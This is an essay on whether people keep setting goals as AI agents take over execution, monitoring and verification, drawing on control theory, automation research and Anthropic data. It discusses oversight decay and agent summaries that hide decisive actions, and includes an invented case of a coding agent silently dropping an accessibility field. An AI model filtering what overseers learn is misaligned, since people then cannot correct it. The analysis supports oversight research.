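# Can People Keep Setting the Goals When AI Agents Also Watch and Check the Work?

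## What it means for people to set goals while AI agents do the rest

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out many steps toward a goal, using tools, without a person dictating each step. For example, an agent told to "move our customer records to the new database" reads the files, writes the scripts, runs them and fixes what breaks, whereas a chatbot answers a question about databases. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalog of such products, includes a system only if it can break a high-level objective into subgoals and change its surroundings through tools. The companies that build agents mostly recommend that people decide what to do and agents do it. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026), an OpenAI engineer, writes, "Humans steer. Agents execute." Anthropic teaches in a course on mixed teams that a team should write down an overall aim and that "Humans always set it." Microsoft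 describes people who set intent, guardrails and policies and then evaluate the final product.

Suppose four people run an online service for booking restaurant tables. AI agents write its code. Other agents watch its logs (the automatic record of what the software does, including each refused payment), sort and summarize customer messages, and test every change before release. The four people decide what the service should become.

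The example is invented, but teams already work this way. Lopopolo's team began with three engineers in August 2025 and wrote no code by hand. Five months later, its product had about a million lines of code, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 sets of changes. Besides writing the code, the agents queried logs and performance figures and operated the application to reproduce bugs. They also reviewed and often merged one another's changes, which people could review but did not have to.

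### The feedback loop

A thermostat is a simple example of a system that separates setting a goal from carrying it out, with measuring and comparing in between. Someone sets a target temperature. A thermometer measures the air, a comparator subtracts the reading from the target, and if the room is too cold, the furnace comes on. The warmer air changes the reading and the cycle repeats, which engineers call a feedback loop. In Hanover College's *A Model of Control Systems Theory* (2001), the target is 72 degrees, the thermometer reads 65, and the seven-degree gap starts the furnace.

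The lecture notes for the University of Illinois' *ECE 486 Control Systems* give the algebra. Write R for the target, Y for the actual temperature, C for the strength of the controller and P for the way the room responds. The error is R − Y, the controller acts on the error, and with outside disturbances left out the room settles at

Y = R × PC / (1 + PC).

As C grows, the fraction approaches 1, the temperature approaches the target, and the effect of disturbances, such as an open window, shrinks toward zero.

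All this assumes a perfect thermometer. If the thermometer reads N degrees too high, the error that the controller acts on becomes R − (Y + N), and the result changes to

Y = (R − N) × PC / (1 + PC).

If the target is 72 and the thermometer reads five degrees high, the room settles at 67 while the display shows 72. A stronger controller only brings the room closer to 67, and a better furnace won't help. Someone who feels cold might find the fault, but nobody will find it by looking only at the display.

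The booking service has the same parts:

| Part of the loop | Thermostat | Booking service | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 72 degrees | Fewer customers give up halfway through a booking | The team |
| Sensing | Thermometer | Logs, customer messages, test results | Agents |
| Comparison | Subtraction | Watching the live service, checking each change | Agents |
| Action | Furnace | New code | Agents |

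Sensing here means gathering information about the state of the world, including changes nobody asked about. It is a separate job from acting, and engineers treated it that way when they later divided automation into four stages. Comparison takes two forms, monitoring and verification. Monitoring is watching a running process for signs that something is wrong, as when an agent notices that payments have begun to fail. Verification is judging whether a piece of work is correct and fit for its purpose, as when an agent tests a new booking form. Execution is choosing and carrying out the steps toward a goal that someone has already set.

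"People direct, AI executes" means that people set the goal and agents act on it, but it doesn't specify who observes what is happening and who compares that with the goal. When agents could only execute, this hardly mattered, because people did both anyway when they read complaints and tried out the software. Once agents take over that work, the slogan describes a quite different arrangement.

The booking service could go wrong even if every part works. Suppose the coding agent shortens the form by removing an optional box where customers could ask for, say, a table without steps. The tests pass because none of them covered the box. A customer in a wheelchair arrives at a restaurant with stairs and complains to the staff, who write to the booking service, where an agent files the message under "restaurant problems". Meanwhile, the team sees on a chart that fewer people give up on the form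 halfway, and has good reason to think the change worked.

### People as goal-setting sensors

Goal-setting is deciding what should be achieved, what counts as done and when the aim should change. A thermostat never does the last of these. In his 1991 article *Teaching Smart People How to Learn*, Argyris imagined one that could ask, "Why am I set at 68 degrees?" He called keeping to a fixed target single-loop learning and questioning the target double-loop learning. The management consultants he had studied for 15 years were good at single-loop learning but poor at questioning their own assumptions. He blamed their success, arguing that people who rarely fail get little practice in learning from failure. His close case studies cover only one profession, so they can't show how common the pattern is, but a team whose agents nearly always hit the target is in a similar position, with few failures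 to learn from.

A goal-setting sensor is a person who notices what matters in a situation and sets or changes the goal accordingly. In the booking team, this is whoever hears about the customer and the stairs and concludes that "fewer abandoned bookings" was too narrow an aim. No existing measurement showed this, so the person had to come across the fact and see that it mattered, which takes some contact with customers and restaurants. Someone who reads only the agents' summaries can still change the goal, but using only facts the agents selected.

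People can notice a problem and leave an AI agent to find the cause. In 2026 AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, released an agent that investigates faults in running software, and described its use at Zenchef, which runs a restaurant reservation platform. A problem that affected customers surfaced during a company hackathon, when most engineers were busy, and monitoring showed nothing significant. The team pasted a description into the agent, which ruled out the login system, looked at recent deployments, and traced the fault to a misconfigured access permission. This took 20 to 30 minutes, compared with the one to two hours a person would have needed.

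The agent was much faster at finding the cause, but people brought it the problem. They had an independent channel, meaning a source of information about the work or the world that does not pass through the agents they direct. Companies can also automate more of the noticing. For example, AWS offers agents that run on a schedule, read the past 24 hours of logs and flag anything unusual. Such an agent helps the team see more of what is in the logs, but the restaurant with the stairs would not be there.

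### Supervisory control, and which parts of it agents can take

Engineers worked with an earlier form of this arrangement in aircraft, power stations and factories. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, reported on a workshop about what they called supervisory control, the human work of starting, watching and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. They took the name from office supervisors, who give general directives to staff. The staff turn these into detailed actions and summarize the results for the supervisor.

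In Sheridan and Hennessy's account, the supervisor has five roles, which form a cycle: plan, instruct the computer, monitor, intervene when necessary, and learn from the experience to plan better. Monitoring and small adjustments follow each other within moments, but what the supervisor learns feeds back into planning only after a long delay. Sheridan and Hennessy also held that such systems can never close completely, because the supervisor must remain able to set subgoals. They noted that the supervisor "always sees and acts through the computer" and so may not know how it is really operating.

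Coding agents have rearranged the five roles. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers use agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw how they supervised. Instructing had largely merged into planning, because agents can act on a plan written in ordinary language. Developers spent some of the time they would have spent monitoring just waiting, and meanwhile directed other agents or, in one case, watched YouTube. Judging the finished work, which Sheridan had counted as part of monitoring, had become a separate stage. Learning often meant updating a file that would guide the agent next time.

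| Role | What the supervisor does in the 1984 account | Can agents take it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sets subgoals and decides what to hand to the computer | In part. Agents draft and criticize plans, and people choose the aim |
| Instruct | Programs the plan into the computer | Mostly. Agents work out detailed steps from a general request |
| Monitor | Watches the automatic operation and adjusts it | Mostly, wherever the signs appear in data that agents can read |
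| Intervene | Breaks in to stop a task or take over | For many routine faults. People still halt runs and make some repairs by hand |
| Learn | Draws lessons from experience for the next plan | In part. Agents can store and reuse lessons, but this does not teach the supervisor |

Sheridan's *Automation* lists diagnosing problems as a separate sixth function. Agents can do this too, as Zenchef's case shows.

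Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, think people should mostly stop watching agents step by step. Their example is an agent that handles a researcher's mail, dozens of messages an hour. If she approves each reply, she might as well write them herself, and if she looks only at overall patterns, she learns of any harm too late. They propose that before the agent starts, she set rules and values and specify when it must stop and ask. She would then inspect the results and revise the rules. In Sheridan's terms, human effort shifts from monitoring to planning, instructing and learning.

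This seems right about the burden of constant watching. The weak point is the inspection afterward, which relies on logs and on justifications that the system itself produced. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) explains that the work of checking moves elsewhere when step-by-step supervision stops, and that a short report on a long run can hide the point at which the agent took the decisive action. Baum and colleagues do count failed inspection among the ways their scheme can fail. But if the researcher knows about her correspondence only through the agent that conducts it, her next set of rules won't account for whatever the agent left out.

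In the 1984 cycle, the supervisor learns from experience and gets better. When the lesson goes into a file instead, the agent's next attempt may improve while the person knows no more than before. Some of the developers whose online discussions Park and colleagues analyzed seem aware of this. One still writes the difficult architectural parts by hand to force himself or herself to understand what the agent is building, and another says careful planning gives a clear picture of the system before any code exists. These are developers' own accounts of good habits, and nobody in the study tested whether the understanding lasts.

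### When a division of labor is stable

A division of labor is stable if its ordinary operation maintains the human abilities and information it depends on. The booking team's arrangement depends on people who know what customers want, can recognize a bad change and can step in when an agent is stuck. The team used to maintain this knowledge and skill by writing its own code and answering its own mail. Now it may do neither in a normal week. It can rely on what it learned earlier for some time, and its results may be excellent throughout, but its knowledge and skills fade and the arrangement doesn't renew them.

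An arrangement can be *stable* without being *good*, because a team could keep every skill it needs and still choose foolish goals. An unstable arrangement also doesn't have to be abandoned. If the four people spend every Friday morning reading unsorted customer messages and repairing a fault by hand, that work becomes part of ordinary operation, and the arrangement may pass the test. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), which connects decades of automation research to present agents, argues that overseeing agents degrades the overseer. It also describes a possible loop in which training reinforces the degraded oversight. If the paper is right, the default arrangement fails the test, and someone has to deliberately add maintenance like the Friday work.

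People can still set goals if they control the agents, as when the booking team types a new instruction and the agents follow it. Whether they set goals well depends on what they know and can judge, which even full control does not give them. The team with the shortened form had complete authority over its agents and used it to pursue an aim that shut some customers out.

Whether people could notice that they no longer set goals well is a harder question, because feeling in charge is poor evidence. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examined how 36 people oversaw agents that wrote code. Participants ran tests and inspected output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed level from task to task, while their success at finding defects varied a good deal. Code can be checked against a right answer, but no test fails when someone chooses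 a bad goal, so I expect confidence to be no better a guide to how well people set goals.

Oversight can also fail for a long time without anyone noticing. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how, long before any particular failure gets through, reviewers come to trust automated output too much, tire of approval requests and may eventually lose the knowledge they need to oversee the work. The booking team's chart of abandoned bookings would not show this decline, but a phone call from the restaurant with the stairs might, if a person answers it.

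## How engineers have divided work between people and machines

Designers of aircraft, factories and power stations also had to divide tasks between people and machines, which they call function allocation. Their methods became more detailed over 70 years, but most only help decide who should do each task now, without considering what people will still know or be able to do after machines have done the other tasks for a few years.

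### Lists of what people and machines do better

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control whose authors compared people with the machines of the day. Engineers still cite the two lists:

| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint lights and sounds | Responding quickly and applying force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repeating routine tasks |
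| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Remembering a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

To use the lists, a designer breaks the work into tasks and gives each one to people or machines, whichever does it better. Under the 1951 lists, the booking team's agents would run the tests and the four people would read the complaints, because complaints call for judgment. But AI models can now read thousands of complaints, recall similar ones and improvise a reply. Each time machines improve, a designer who follows the method moves another task from people to machines, and the method gives no reason to stop.

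Nehemiah Jordan objected in 1963 that comparing people with machines is a mistake because the two are complementary. To compare them on a task, an engineer has to describe the task in engineering terms, with measurable inputs and outputs. Once a task is described that exactly, engineers can usually build a machine that does it better than a person, so the comparison favors the machine. Jordan thought designers should combine the consistency of machines with the flexibility of people, and give people work that keeps them motivated.

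Jordan's picture of machines as consistent but inflexible fits AI agents badly. The agent that traced Zenchef's fault was flexible enough to start from a description in ordinary language. His argument about description is more accurate. "Fewer customers give up halfway through a booking" is a measurable task, and the agents were good at it. Nobody had described the need for a table without steps as a task, so no comparison of skills would have assigned it to anyone. Jordan gave designers a better question than Fitts had, but no procedure for answering it.

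### Ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) were working on remote-controlled underwater machines, which have to do some things on their own because an operator on the surface can't steer every movement. They replaced the choice between person and machine with a scale. In the wording that later researchers adopted, it runs roughly as follows:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
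| 1 | Nothing. The person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
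| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

A designer can use the scale to describe arrangements that Fitts's lists cannot, such as an agent that prepares a change and waits for approval. However, the scale mixes the person's influence over a choice with their knowledge of it. Their influence falls from level 2 to level 6, but levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person finds out after the computer has acted. Someone at level 9 might therefore have full authority to reverse a decision but never learn that the computer had made it.

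A single number also poorly describes a system that does several jobs. An agent that reads all the booking service's mail but can't change anything has a high level of automation for reading and none for making changes. And the scale has no criteria for choosing a level.

### Four stages, each with its own level

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) dealt with both problems by splitting the work into four stages, modeled on a simple account of how people process information:

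1. Information acquisition is gathering and registering data. At a low level, the machine might only point a sensor in the right direction. At a middle level it highlights some items and leaves the rest visible. At a high level it filters, so that the person sees only what it selected.
2. Information analysis is working out what the data mean, for example by combining several readings into one or projecting a trend.
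3. Decision selection is choosing among possible actions. Here the ten levels apply almost unchanged.
4. Action implementation is carrying out the choice.

In a hospital, a machine could flag abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment and run the pump that delivers the drug. The level of automation can differ from stage to stage. A doctor might accept an automatic diagnosis and still choose the treatment, or make the diagnosis and leave the treatment to a program.

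Parasuraman and colleagues also proposed a procedure for choosing the levels. The designer picks a provisional level for each stage, then asks whether it would overload people or leave them with too little to do, and whether they would still know what is going on, check the machine when they should, and keep their skills. If the answers are acceptable, the designer considers how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be, then adjusts the levels and repeats the process. The designer can highly automate the first two stages if the automation is reliable, but should be more cautious about automating decisions when mistakes would have serious consequences.

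Suppose the booking team hands over its work in three steps:

| Stage | Early 2025: agents execute | Early 2026: agents also check | Late 2026: agents also sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Low. People read messages and logs | Low | High. Agents read everything and pass on a selection |
| Information analysis | Low. People work out what is going wrong | Low | High. Agents group and summarize the messages |
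| Decision selection | Level 5. An agent proposes how to build a change and a person approves | Level 7. Agents choose and report every change | Level 9. Agents report the changes they consider notable |
| Action implementation | High. Agents write and install code | High | High |
| Checking finished work | Low. People try out each change | High. Agents test and approve | High |

Checking has its own row because it is not one of the scheme's four stages. It repeats all four: collecting test results, interpreting them, deciding whether the change is acceptable, and releasing or rejecting it. Goal-setting does not appear because the scheme starts after someone has chosen the goal.

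In early 2025, someone on the team tries out the shortened form and has a fair chance of noticing that the box for special requests is missing. By early 2026 nobody tries it out, but the team still reads its mail and would hear from the customer who encountered the stairs. The last step, letting an agent sort the messages, removes the team's remaining way of finding out about the other agents' mistakes. It still looks like the safest of the three steps, because sorting a message installs nothing and a sorting error does little harm.

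A careful designer could catch this, since the 2000 procedure includes checking whether people still know what is going on. But the harm from automating one stage depends on what people have already given up at the others. The team could judge each step separately, find it reasonable, and still end up with an arrangement it would not have chosen at the start.

Designers can also easily automate more stages than they intend. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that AI tools meant to support decisions often automate the person's own analysis, leaving them a passive supervisor who may reflect and learn less. For example, an agent may present the summary "customers find the form too long" as information, but it already includes a diagnosis and nearly a decision.

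### What automation leaves for people to do

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, asked what work remained for people in plants that engineers had already automated. She described designers who regard the human operator as unreliable and automate as much as possible. The operator gets "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate." Nobody chose these tasks because they suit a person or belong together. Designers also make mistakes, which can become a major source of trouble in the plant.

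Besides these leftover tasks, the operator has to watch the automatic system and take over if it fails. Bainbridge thought both jobs were harder than they looked. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly, with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots in both directions. Without practice, experienced operators gradually lose this skill, and then can't tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy control. Yet a person usually takes over because something unusual has happened, which calls for more skill than normal running does.

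The operator also needs to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly from an automatic system has not had that time to prepare.

She cited experiments in which even motivated people could not watch a quiet display attentively for more than about half an hour. Designers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. A good controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If someone leaves a window open in winter, a thermostat runs the furnace harder and the room stays at 72 degrees, so nobody notices until the furnace can't keep up.

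Bainbridge's most serious point is that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." Engineers install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than people do, weighing more factors in less time. They then ask a person to check that it decides correctly. The person cannot repeat the computer's work at the same speed, and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. If human judgment was too weak to make the decision, it is unclear what the person would judge by.

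One solution is to make the computer decide in a way and at a speed that a person can follow, even if this is less efficient. Current coding teams mostly do the opposite. Lopopolo's team, for example, merged roughly 14 sets of changes each working day without requiring anyone to read them.

Only some of this applies to software. Bainbridge wrote about plants where a fault can become dangerous within seconds or minutes. She saw little difficulty where a shutdown is simple and cheap, and she ended by saying that people working without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. The booking team can usually restore yesterday's version of its software and take its time finding the fault, so having to take over suddenly is less of a worry for the team than for a reactor crew. The team still has to judge the agents' decisions, however, and extra time only helps someone who knows what to look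 for. The blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's analysis to this kind of office work, where a human operator monitors the agents and may step in.

Bainbridge wrote that lists like Fitts's were no longer enough, because they leave out how the person and computer work together and how the person stays skilled and motivated. She added that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training, and called this perhaps the final irony. In *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) use "irony" to mean a solution that makes a problem worse. They extend her idea beyond automation to their own field's remedies, including training, procedures and design.

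### Why handing over one task changes the others

Dekker and Woods (2002) argued that when a machine takes over a task, the people around it get new work, need different knowledge, and can make errors that were impossible before. Their title, *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, makes fun of the formula behind the lists, "men are better at, machines are better at". The lists assume that a machine can take over a person's task while everything around the task stays the same, which Dekker and Woods called the substitution myth. They thought the ten levels and the four stages had the same fault, because they still describe how much each side does. They considered it more useful to ask how people and machines can coordinate.

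The booking team's mail is an example, because answering customers also informed decisions about what to build next. The person who answered 40 messages a day learned which restaurants had stairs, which customers phoned because the form confused them, and what people had stopped complaining about. When an agent takes over the mail, the task of deciding what to build is nominally the same, but the person doing it has lost their main source of knowledge. The change also creates new work, because someone has to tell the agent which messages matter, which is difficult to do in advance, and someone has to judge whether the summaries are any good.

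Bainbridge described a small case from Ephrath's research in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. If adding a computer only divided up the tasks, the aid should have helped or at worst made no difference.

Another response is to change the division of work to suit the situation. Pilots, for example, may fly the takeoff by hand and leave navigation en route to the autopilot. The experiments Bainbridge reviewed gave no simple rule for when to shift. People controlled a single simple process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. Pilots reported thinking less far ahead when the autopilot was handling unusual conditions outside the aircraft. When the aircraft itself had an emergency, they planned more, presumably because the autopilot freed them to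 think. Bainbridge added that a person has to know which tasks the computer is handling and how, or the two will have the same problems as a human team whose responsibilities are unclear.

Dekker and Woods are convincing about the effects that designers overlook, but their advice to "coordinate well" doesn't settle whether a team should let an agent answer its mail. The team can at least use the four stages to see what it would be giving up.

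### Whether more automation does more harm when it fails

These arguments suggest that automation improves ordinary results and makes failures worse. Researchers call this predicted pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues tested the prediction in 2014 by pooling 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted automation as greater if it had a higher level within a stage or covered a later stage.

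The experiments measured different things in different units, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions within each one. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. Take every possible pair of conditions and let A be the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, and D the number they put in opposite orders. Leaving ties aside,

τ = (A − D) / (A + D).

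If performance rises with every increase in automation, τ is 1. If it falls with every increase, τ is −1. The averages were:

| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average τ with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| People's awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

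The first result is strong. The next two are weaker but statistically significant, and the drop in workload narrowly missed significance. Onnasch and colleagues found no middle level that gave the benefits without the drawback. The trade-off looked largest when automation moved from analyzing information to selecting decisions. In the six experiments that included this shift, τ was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown.

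The −0.90 calls for caution because only two of the six experiments report a figure for performance after a breakdown, and members of the meta-analysis team ran both. Rankings also show the direction of an effect but not its size. In 14 of the 18 experiments, the participants were students.

Even a moderate trade-off could matter, though. Suppose an agent's change saves the team S hours when it is right and costs L hours when it is wrong, and that it is wrong with probability p. The average gain is (1 − p)S − pL, which is positive only if

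p < S / (S + L).

If a good change saves 1 hour and a bad one loses 49, the agent is worth using as long as it fails less than once in 50 changes. If the team automates further, a good change might save 2 hours but a bad one might lose 198, because nobody remembers how the software works. The agent would then have to fail less than once in 100 changes, half the previous limit, even though each good change saves twice as much time.

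Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that the effect exists outside the laboratory. Their presentation *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) lists control-room studies of automation going back to 1997. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reports their direct test with licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews carried out realistic procedures with a computerized procedure system, either by hand or at one of three higher degrees of automation. More automation did not worsen the crews' performance when something failed, and it did not reduce their workload. It improved their awareness of the situation, the opposite of what was predicted. In an exchange with another researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that models based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in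 complex systems.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied in 2020 with five objections:

- The wrong thing failed. A valve in the plant failed to close, while the procedure system went on working. Help from a working system could well make it easier to deal with a broken valve.
- The awareness measure asked which readings were important at the time. An operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
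- The operators' own ratings did show them feeling more out of touch as automation increased, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight.
- With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference.
- It included no measure of routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine performance and performance in a failure.

The objection about the valve is the most damaging, because the lumberjack effect concerns people who have relied on a system that then fails. Still, Wickens and colleagues accept that few of their 18 experiments studied real operators in realistic settings, and they leave open whether the effect extends to such work. The simulator study doesn't refute the effect, but it counts against assuming that results from students in a laboratory apply to trained crews.

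The two sides also disagree about what counts as an automation failure. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) argues that definitions can be too narrow as well as too broad, and uses three aviation safety events to challenge a narrow one. The definition matters for AI agents, as the shortened booking form shows. A laboratory breakdown is obvious, so the person knows to take over, but the form was shortened without any breakdown to signal that someone should.

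The 18 experiments also didn't test the order in which the booking team gave up its work, because none compared heavy automation of an early stage with light automation of a later one. People who choose goals from information that agents gathered are in roughly that position, since the early stages are fully automated and people still make the final decision. The 2014 results give reason to worry about these people but don't show how much.

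### Counting the ability that people keep

Parasuraman and colleagues already listed skill loss among the things a designer should check. In *The generative paradox* (October 2026), Trifonov and Levit propose planning for and measuring the abilities people keep, alongside the quality of the work. They call this developmental function allocation. They write mainly about education, but include professional work such as repairing software.

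In their method, the designer starts by naming the "consequential act", the piece of reasoning through which people develop or maintain the ability in question. To identify it, the designer uses the aims of the work, expert analysis, the mistakes novices typically make, and what people would need to do if the system failed. When software breaks, for example, the consequential act is working out the cause. An agent can supply a repair that restores service but leave the engineer no better at diagnosis. The person should therefore attempt the consequential act before the AI gives its answer. Later, someone tests what that person can do without equivalent help.

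Trifonov and Levit distinguish understanding, justifying a result, detecting errors, recovering from failure and adapting to new conditions, and would not combine them into one score. They also record separately whether the person has the authority and opportunity to use these abilities. Someone may spot an error but lack permission to correct it or, like the booking team with its shortened form, have full permission but not notice the error.

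Trifonov and Levit suggest treating an organization's ability as a stock that grows with practice and shrinks when people stop practicing or leave. A company could then track how many people can work independently, how well they recover when automation fails, and whether newcomers are learning. This comes close to measuring whether a division of labor is stable, but Trifonov and Levit stress that the stock is a hypothesis and that nobody has validated a way to measure it.

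The paper proposes an experiment but does not report one. Researchers would randomly assign learners either to attempt a key inference before seeing it or to see it first and then explain it. After a delay, the learners would solve a new version without help. Trifonov and Levit predict that those who tried first will do better, with a smaller advantage or none for people who had already mastered the inference or lacked the background to attempt it. A result precise enough to rule out a meaningful advantage would count against the prediction.

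A harder problem for the booking team is choosing which work people should keep doing themselves. Trifonov and Levit reasonably allow people to delegate routine work, such as transcription, that doesn't exercise the ability they want to keep. Answering customers' mail looks like that kind of work, so a team that wanted to maintain its engineers' skills would probably keep software design and diagnosis for them and give the mail to an agent. The team might realize what it had been learning from the mail only after some time without it.

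## Which parts of the work AI agents have taken over

Every session with a coding agent leaves a transcript of what the person asked for and what the agent decided without asking. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) draws on about 400,000 such sessions between some 235,000 people and Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026.

### Who decides in a coding session

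Anthropic had an AI model list the meaningful decisions in each transcript and credit each one to the person or to Claude. Planning decisions were about what to do, which approach to take or what counts as done. Execution decisions were about which files to change, what code to write or which commands to run. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

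Suppose someone on the booking team decides to shorten the form and to call the job done once the tests pass. Claude decides to shorten it by removing optional boxes, which shuts out the customer in the wheelchair. All three are planning decisions, and the person made two of them, which is close to the average share.

Planning here includes more than setting goals, so the 70% doesn't show how many of the goals people chose. Anthropic also didn't classify where people got the information they based their decisions on, so if an agent reports that customers find a form too long and a person then asks for a shorter one, the decision counts as the person's.

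The model also rated how well each person seemed to know the task, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and who corrected whom. The rating reflects knowledge of the subject and doesn't require programming skill. An accountant who has never used Python can rank as an expert if she tells Claude exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and catches the case it gets wrong.

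A session counted as a verified success if the model judged that the person had achieved their goal and found at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices met this standard in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people rated intermediate or higher. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, subject, estimated value and month. In sessions that ran into trouble, the verified success rate was 4% for novices and 15% for experts. Software professionals did only slightly better overall than people in other occupations (30% against 26%).

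Knowing the subject therefore seems to matter more than knowing how to program. But part of the gap may come from the method, because the expertise rating and the outcome both came from the same transcript. Someone whose session goes badly has more chances to be corrected, and so to look like a novice.

Experts also delegated more per prompt. A typical expert prompt led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice, so experts, who are best able to check the work, had more to review after each request.

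Anthropic left out non-interactive use, where Claude works without a person exchanging prompts with it, although it said such use makes up a substantial share of activity. People presumably make fewer of the decisions there, so the 70% describes the use in which they are most involved. Even in interactive sessions, the work is spreading beyond writing code. Over seven months, the share of sessions spent operating software, which includes monitoring systems, grew from 14% to 21%, while the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%.

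### When agents produce more than people can read

A typical session has about four prompts, and Claude writes an average of 2,400 words in response to each. Reading all of it would take nearly 40 minutes at 250 words a minute, which is manageable for one session but not for dozens.

Agents at Anthropic produce far more than its employees can read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, the agents employees directed were running for six hours for every hour the employees worked. *The Missing Junior* (Token Runner, 2026) explains that this calculation assumes a 40-hour week for employees and excludes any wait by an agent longer than 30 minutes. Three agents running for an hour count as three hours, so the ratio doesn't mean that agents did six times as much work.

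Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions was spent waiting for a person.

Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, goes through the study's estimates of how long a person would need to read one week's output from their agents:

| Department | Reading time | Share of a 40-hour week |
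|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 hours | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 hours | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 hours | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 hours | 1,060% |

AI agents produce more output in a week than engineers have time to read. They have no reason to read every line, but someone or something has to choose which lines the engineers see.

Employees responded with work on managing the agents, which Wilmers and colleagues call meta-work. Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese account of the study, gives examples such as writing standing instructions, designing monitoring dashboards and arranging for agents to review one another. Meta-work rose from about 10% of employees' interactive Claude sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. These are shares of sessions, so they don't show how much of the working day meta-work took.

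One engineer had an agent sort the requests that other agents sent. Agents are poor at conveying urgency, and an engineer compared them to children who make as much fuss about an unopened juice box as about a bleeding finger. Hochstein attributes this to agents not having a good understanding of what the engineer is doing and wants. A sorting agent could have the same weakness. The engineer can tell it which kinds of problems to treat as urgent, but only those the engineer has already thought of.

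When people could no longer watch all their agents, they built tools to do the monitoring. Agents can take over monitoring this way without anyone deciding that they should. A dashboard or a sorting agent solves the problem of having too much to read, but it also selects what the person learns about the work.

The one measure of code quality that Wallstreetcn describes is how much of the code was gone or reversed within 90 days. Wilmers and colleagues found no significant difference on this measure between agents' code and code the same employee wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the software. But people usually reverse a change only after noticing a fault, so the shortened booking form, which passed its tests and improved the chart, would have counted as good code.

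Agents also do many of the well-defined tasks that companies used to give beginners. The junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026. About a third of its machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software managers said in April 2026 that they were hiring less because of AI. Token Runner notes that the company tripled in size in a year and its technical hiring kept growing, so the smaller share doesn't mean an equally large drop in the number of junior hires. Hiring managers now put more weight on judgment and autonomy. Hochstein asks where senior engineers will come from if the industry stops hiring junior ones.

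Anthropic makes the agents its staff use, and few employers have gone as far, but the change in hiring also appears elsewhere. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring.

### Planning has begun to move as well

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute (covered by Decrypt in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, 2026). "Steer or contribute" could mean designing a change or making one small correction, so people are still involved in most changes but may not be doing the planning.

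DeepMind also saw no significant speed-up in its own progress. But in November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its own successors was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two accounts of the pace are hard to reconcile, but people could be steering most changes whichever is right.

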